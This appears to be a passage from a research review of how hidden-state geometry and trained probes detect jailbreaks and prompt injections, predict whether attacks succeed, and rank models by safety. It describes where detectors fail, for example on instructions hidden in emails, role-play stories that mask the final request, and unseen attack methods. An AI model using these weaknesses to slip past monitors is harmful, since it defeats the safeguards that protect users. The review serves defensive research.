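Fomin tried to remove information about the source by deleting the 16 directions in the hidden states that best distinguished the datasets, but accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Deleting the dataset directions improved detection by 21 points on one set of injected emails but reduced it by 34 on InjecAgent, so some of these directions also help to identify attacks. Six other remedies changed average accuracy by at most one point.

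Fomin also tested a geometric detector under these conditions. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's hidden state to the mean of known attacks and to the mean of known harmless prompts, then assigns the prompt to the nearer class. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It was about as good as the probe on several kinds of direct attack and raised fewer false alarms on ordinary emails. It fell furthest behind the probe on prompt injections. On BIPIA, where attackers hide instructions in emails, tables and code, its accuracy was 32% and the probe's was 63%. This may be because a hidden instruction is only a small part of a text that otherwise looks harmless, so the hidden state stays close to the harmless mean.

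This comparison uses labelled attacks for both detectors, so it does not test distance scores that learn only from harmless prompts. It does suggest that replacing a probe with a distance does not remove the dependence on datasets.

The same experiments help explain the guard models' poor results. Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests in Fomin's data but only 29% of jailbreaks, so a detector can beat it on jailbreak collections without being very good. All of these tests also use fixed collections of prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would work against attackers who know about it and try to evade it.

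### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what probes learn by training each one on a harmless dataset and a malicious one. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. But a probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on one set of harmful questions, caught only 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29% of those in HarmBench, two datasets it had not seen. A probe for the larger Gemma 3 27B, trained on a different set of harmful questions, caught 1% of the requests in AdvBench and none in HarmBench.

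Fomin's probe for the same Llama model detected 91% of AdvBench, which was not in its training data, and 43% of HarmBench. It was trained on many more datasets, which probably explains much of the difference. Training on varied attacks therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

A classifier that only counts words and short phrases, without using hidden states, did almost as well as the probes when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A high score on benchmarks like these is therefore no evidence that a detector picks up anything beyond a prompt's wording. A geometric detector should also have to outperform a word-counting classifier, and neither CurvaLID nor the ID classifier has been compared with one.

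Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes were responding to the harmful content of requests or to their form. They asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets to break the pattern of the original requests, and the probes flagged at most 17% of them.

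Some of the altered prompts, like the bread example, are oddly worded, so the probes may have reacted partly to the wording. But the probes also flagged 40 to 80% of the questions in XSTest, which are naturally worded and safe but contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The models themselves can usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in two harmful and two harmless datasets. The researchers did not report the same test on the altered prompts or XSTest, so the models might misclassify lookalikes too.

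Neither of the geometric studies reports results on harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. The ID of a token cloud will probably be poor at separating such prompts from real attacks. Suppose two prompts share a 600-token role-play story and differ only in the final request, which is harmless in one and dangerous in the other. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the two clouds are identical except for the last few points, and their IDs will be almost the same at every layer. A detector that uses only those IDs can learn to recognize the story but can hardly distinguish the two requests. It might still be useful where almost everyone who sends such a story is attempting a jailbreak, but it would also flag people who are only writing fiction.

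## Can geometry tell whether an attack will succeed?

CurvaLID and the intrinsic-dimension classifier try to recognize attacks, but neither predicts whether a particular model will refuse an attack or comply with it. Even a detector that recognizes every attack may give no information about which ones will succeed. Suppose researchers send a model 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts and get these results:

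| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless prompt | 20 | 480 |

A perfect attack detector gives all 500 attacks the same high score, so its AUROC for separating the 50 successful attacks from the 450 failed ones is 0.5. A perfect predictor of refusal, however, cannot distinguish the 50 successful attacks from the 480 harmless prompts that the model answered.

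The choice of comparison group can make the attack detector appear to predict which attacks succeed. If researchers compare the 50 successful attacks with all 950 other prompts, the detector's AUROC rises to 0.76 because it ranks every successful attack above the 500 harmless prompts, even though it still cannot distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

Success also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts and found that the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 22% to 80%. CurvaLID scores only the user's prompt, so it would give each attack the same score under all 100 system prompts.

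The labels are another source of error. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) considers a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes. If all 50 attempts at each harmful goal fail, this judge will still count about 39.5% of the goals as successes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Hidden states seem to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the model's tendency to refuse it. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for safe requests, harmful requests it refused and harmful requests it answered. The researchers reduced the states to two dimensions and drew one line separating safe from harmful requests and another separating refused from answered ones. In the deeper layers, the lines were nearly at right angles. A two-dimensional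 picture leaves out most of the information in a hidden state, but *HARC* (2026) also found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, and it reported the same structure in five model families.

According to *Minionese* (2026), earlier work by Zhao and colleagues showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A geometric sign of harmfulness could therefore look the same in successful and failed attacks.

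Han and colleagues used this separation to predict unsafe answers. They trained one probe to estimate the probability that a request is harmful and another to estimate the probability that the model will comply, then multiplied the two probabilities. A request with a 95% chance of being harmful and an 80% chance of compliance scores 0.76. If the chance of compliance is 10%, the same request scores 0.095.

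This method had an F1 score above 85% before the model wrote anything. F1 is high only if a detector catches most unsafe answers and most of its alarms are correct. A single probe trained to predict unsafe answers directly scored at least four points lower. After the model wrote three tokens, the method's F1 passed 90%. The improvement came from the compliance probe, since the harmfulness probe got worse when it read tokens from the answer.

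The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes guardrail probes for 29 open models that separately score the user's intent and the safety of the answer while the model writes. All of these are trained probes, not neighbour-based scores.

### Predicting success from the prompt

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether hidden states can predict an attack's success before the model begins its answer. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, gave the resulting prompts to five open models, and used a language model to judge which attacks succeeded. They trained probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, using equal numbers of successes and failures. On new prompts from the same attack methods, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

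The probes may have done this largely by recognizing the attack method. Success rates varied widely between methods. With Gemma 7B, for example, the median method worked on 4% of requests and the best on 35%. Suppose a role-play attack succeeds 80 times in 100 and a misspelling attack succeeds 10 times in 100. Predicting that every role-play prompt will succeed and every misspelled one will fail is correct 85% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish the role-play prompts that work from those that fail.

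Kirch and colleagues also trained probes without each of the ten most successful attack methods in turn, then tested them on the missing method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better on only one model, from Mistral, which had no safety fine-tuning. Probes that predict the success of known attacks may therefore fail on a new one.

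*TuCo* (2025) tests a statistic that needs no labelled examples. At each layer, it splits the change in the last token's hidden state into the part that the original pre-trained layer would have produced and the part due to fine-tuning, which includes safety training. If P and F are the sums of these parts over all layers, then

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

TuCo is 0.2 when P has size 80 and F has size 20. If jailbreaks succeed by weakening the influence of fine-tuning, successful attacks should have lower TuCo values.

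TuCo's AUROC for identifying successful attacks ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 across six models. The lowest figure means little because almost no attacks succeeded on that model. Successful attacks were also compared with a group that included harmless prompts and harmful requests with no attack string. Llama 2 7B rarely answered harmful requests without the string, and TuCo separated requests with and without it almost perfectly. TuCo's AUROC of 0.83 for success on that model may therefore come partly from detecting the attack string, like the 0.76 in the example above. The paper presents TuCo as a tool for analysis, not for detecting jailbreaks.

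### After the answer has begun

*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a Dartmouth College study by Xu, uses a score closer to the neighbour-based ones in earlier sections. Xu gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 800 harmful requests with attack strings added. The model refused 752 and complied with 47. Xu averaged the hidden states of each answer's first eight tokens, then measured the mean distance from that average to the five nearest refusals in the training set and to the five nearest harmful answers. The score is the first distance minus the second, so a high score suggests compliance.

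The test set had 226 refusals and 14 harmful answers. At the layer where the training groups were most distinct, the detector's AUROC was 0.960, with a standard error of roughly 0.04. Its accuracy was 88.3% and its F1 was 0.481, which imply that it caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 refusals. Always predicting a refusal would have been 94.2% accurate but would have missed every harmful answer.

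Harmful answers did not cluster tightly. On average, they were about as far from the nearest refusals (2.91) as from the nearest harmful answers (2.98), whereas refusals were only 1.33 from other refusals. The detector may therefore have worked mainly because refusals resemble one another.

Eight tokens are enough for a model to write a refusal such as "I can't help with that". Xu's labels depended partly on refusal language, so searching the same eight tokens for such phrases might predict success as well as geometry does, but Xu does not report that comparison. The study covers one small model and does not predict success from the prompt alone. Xu tried prompt-only analysis but dropped it because differences in prompt format could have affected the results, and describes prediction from the prompt as still difficult.

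### The missing baseline

The obvious confidence score to compare with geometry is the probability that the model will refuse. Researchers can estimate it by sampling several answers and counting refusals. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) uses less compute by asking the model whether it would comply or refuse and reading the probabilities of the two options. According to the paper, nobody has validated this as a measure of the model's real refusal probability.

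No published study appears to have compared a local statistic, such as LID, density or hubness, with refusal probability as a predictor of attack success. Dimension could be relevant, because *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2024), by Balestriero and colleagues, linked the intrinsic dimension of attention embeddings to a weakening of refusal training. To compare the two predictors, researchers could compute both before the first token of each answer in a collection like Kirch and colleagues', then check how well each separates successful from failed attacks that used the same method.

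### Ranking models by the paths of their hidden states

Geometry might instead help compare whole models. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and judge its answers, is slow and expensive. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method that aims to estimate red-teaming results without generating any answers.

1. Collect four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones (B), jailbreaks (J), plain versions of the same harmful requests (P), and jailbreaks in which a fixed refusal replaces the model's replies (R).
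2. At each turn, record the last token's hidden state just before the model would reply. Over a conversation, these states form a path.
3. Fit a flat surface to the hidden states from ordinary conversations. At each point on a path, measure the angle between the path's direction and the direction leading straight away from the surface. An angle below 90° means that the path is moving away from ordinary behaviour.
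4. Divide the paths into stages and compare the angles for two kinds of conversation at each stage. The measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Adding up the stages gives the separability, or JSS.

The safety score combines two ratios:

score = ½ · JSS(J, B) / JSS(P, B) + ½ · min JSS(J, R) / max JSS(J, R)

The minimum and maximum are over the stages. The first ratio is high if jailbreaks are as distinct from ordinary conversations as plain harmful requests are. The second is high if jailbreaks remain about equally distinct from refusals throughout the conversation. If the ratios are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

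Lin and colleagues say they tested more than 40 models, but their appendix lists 36, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. They compared the scores with results from 21 red-team tests containing over 7,000 cases. They report that the two rankings agreed closely within model families and that agreement declined only mildly as they added more models, but they show the Kendall's tau values only in charts.

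The figures in the paper's appendix suggest much weaker agreement. For 33 of the models, the safety score and the overall red-team score have a tau of only about 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.12 if the rankings are unrelated. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the lowest safety score of the 33, at 0.16, but one of the best red-team results, at 80 out of 100. The table may contain errors, since two models have identical values for both ratios. As printed, though, it does not support using the safety score to rank models from different families.

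The score may be more useful for following one model through training. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to be safer, the separation between jailbreaks and refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs. The rate of unsafe answers changed at about the same time as the separation, so the separation was less useful for predicting it.

Lin and colleagues estimate that the method costs less than 1% as much as live red-teaming. However, it relies on existing jailbreak conversations, so it may miss weaknesses that only new attacks would reveal. They also computed how strongly the model's next-token probabilities favoured refusal words, and this measure correlated with the separation between jailbreaks and refusals (0.54 to 0.70). It requires only the same pass through the model, but they did not test whether it ranks models equally well.

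### Geometry between models

Helm and colleagues measure distances between models, not around an input. They give several models the same m prompts, turn the answers into embeddings with a separate encoder, and find the distance d between two models' answers to each prompt. The distance between the models is

D = √[ (1/m) · Σ d² ]

Helm and colleagues measure the distance between two models by averaging the distances between their answers to the same prompts. If the answers are 0.3 apart on one prompt and 0.4 apart on another, the models are 0.35 apart. They then place the models in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible. They predict how often attacks on a new model will succeed from its position among models they have already tested.

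They collected answers to 2,622 prompts from 82 models by 24 providers. In each of 200 random splits of 79 of these models, they used 50 to predict the success rates of the other 29. With five prompts, every method did better than predicting the average rate of the 50 known models. Combining geometry with the new model's own success rate on the five prompts also did better than predicting the average rate of known models from the same provider.

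Geometry helped most when there were few prompts. The combination reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with fifty, compared with using the new model's own success rate alone. One would expect this pattern from sampling error. If half of all attacks succeed, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 22 percentage points with five attacks and 7 with fifty.

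The Rasch model, a method from educational testing that accounts for some prompts being harder to resist than others, was a stronger baseline. With ten or more prompts, it beat geometry alone. Adding geometry and the sampled success rate to the Rasch model improved its predictions. With five prompts, the average error fell from 12.5 to 10.8 percentage points. Geometry therefore probably added some information, although part of the gain may come from the sampled rate.

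The main results count an attack as successful if the answer has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases, so they measure willingness to answer more than harm. A language model judge ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Harmless prompts were about as useful for locating models as a typical category of harmful prompts, which suggests the distances reflect how models answer in general more than their weaknesses to particular attacks.

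These predictions could help a developer decide which models to test or protect first. But they give only one success rate per model, so if 30% of attacks on a model succeed, the developer cannot tell from them which ones.
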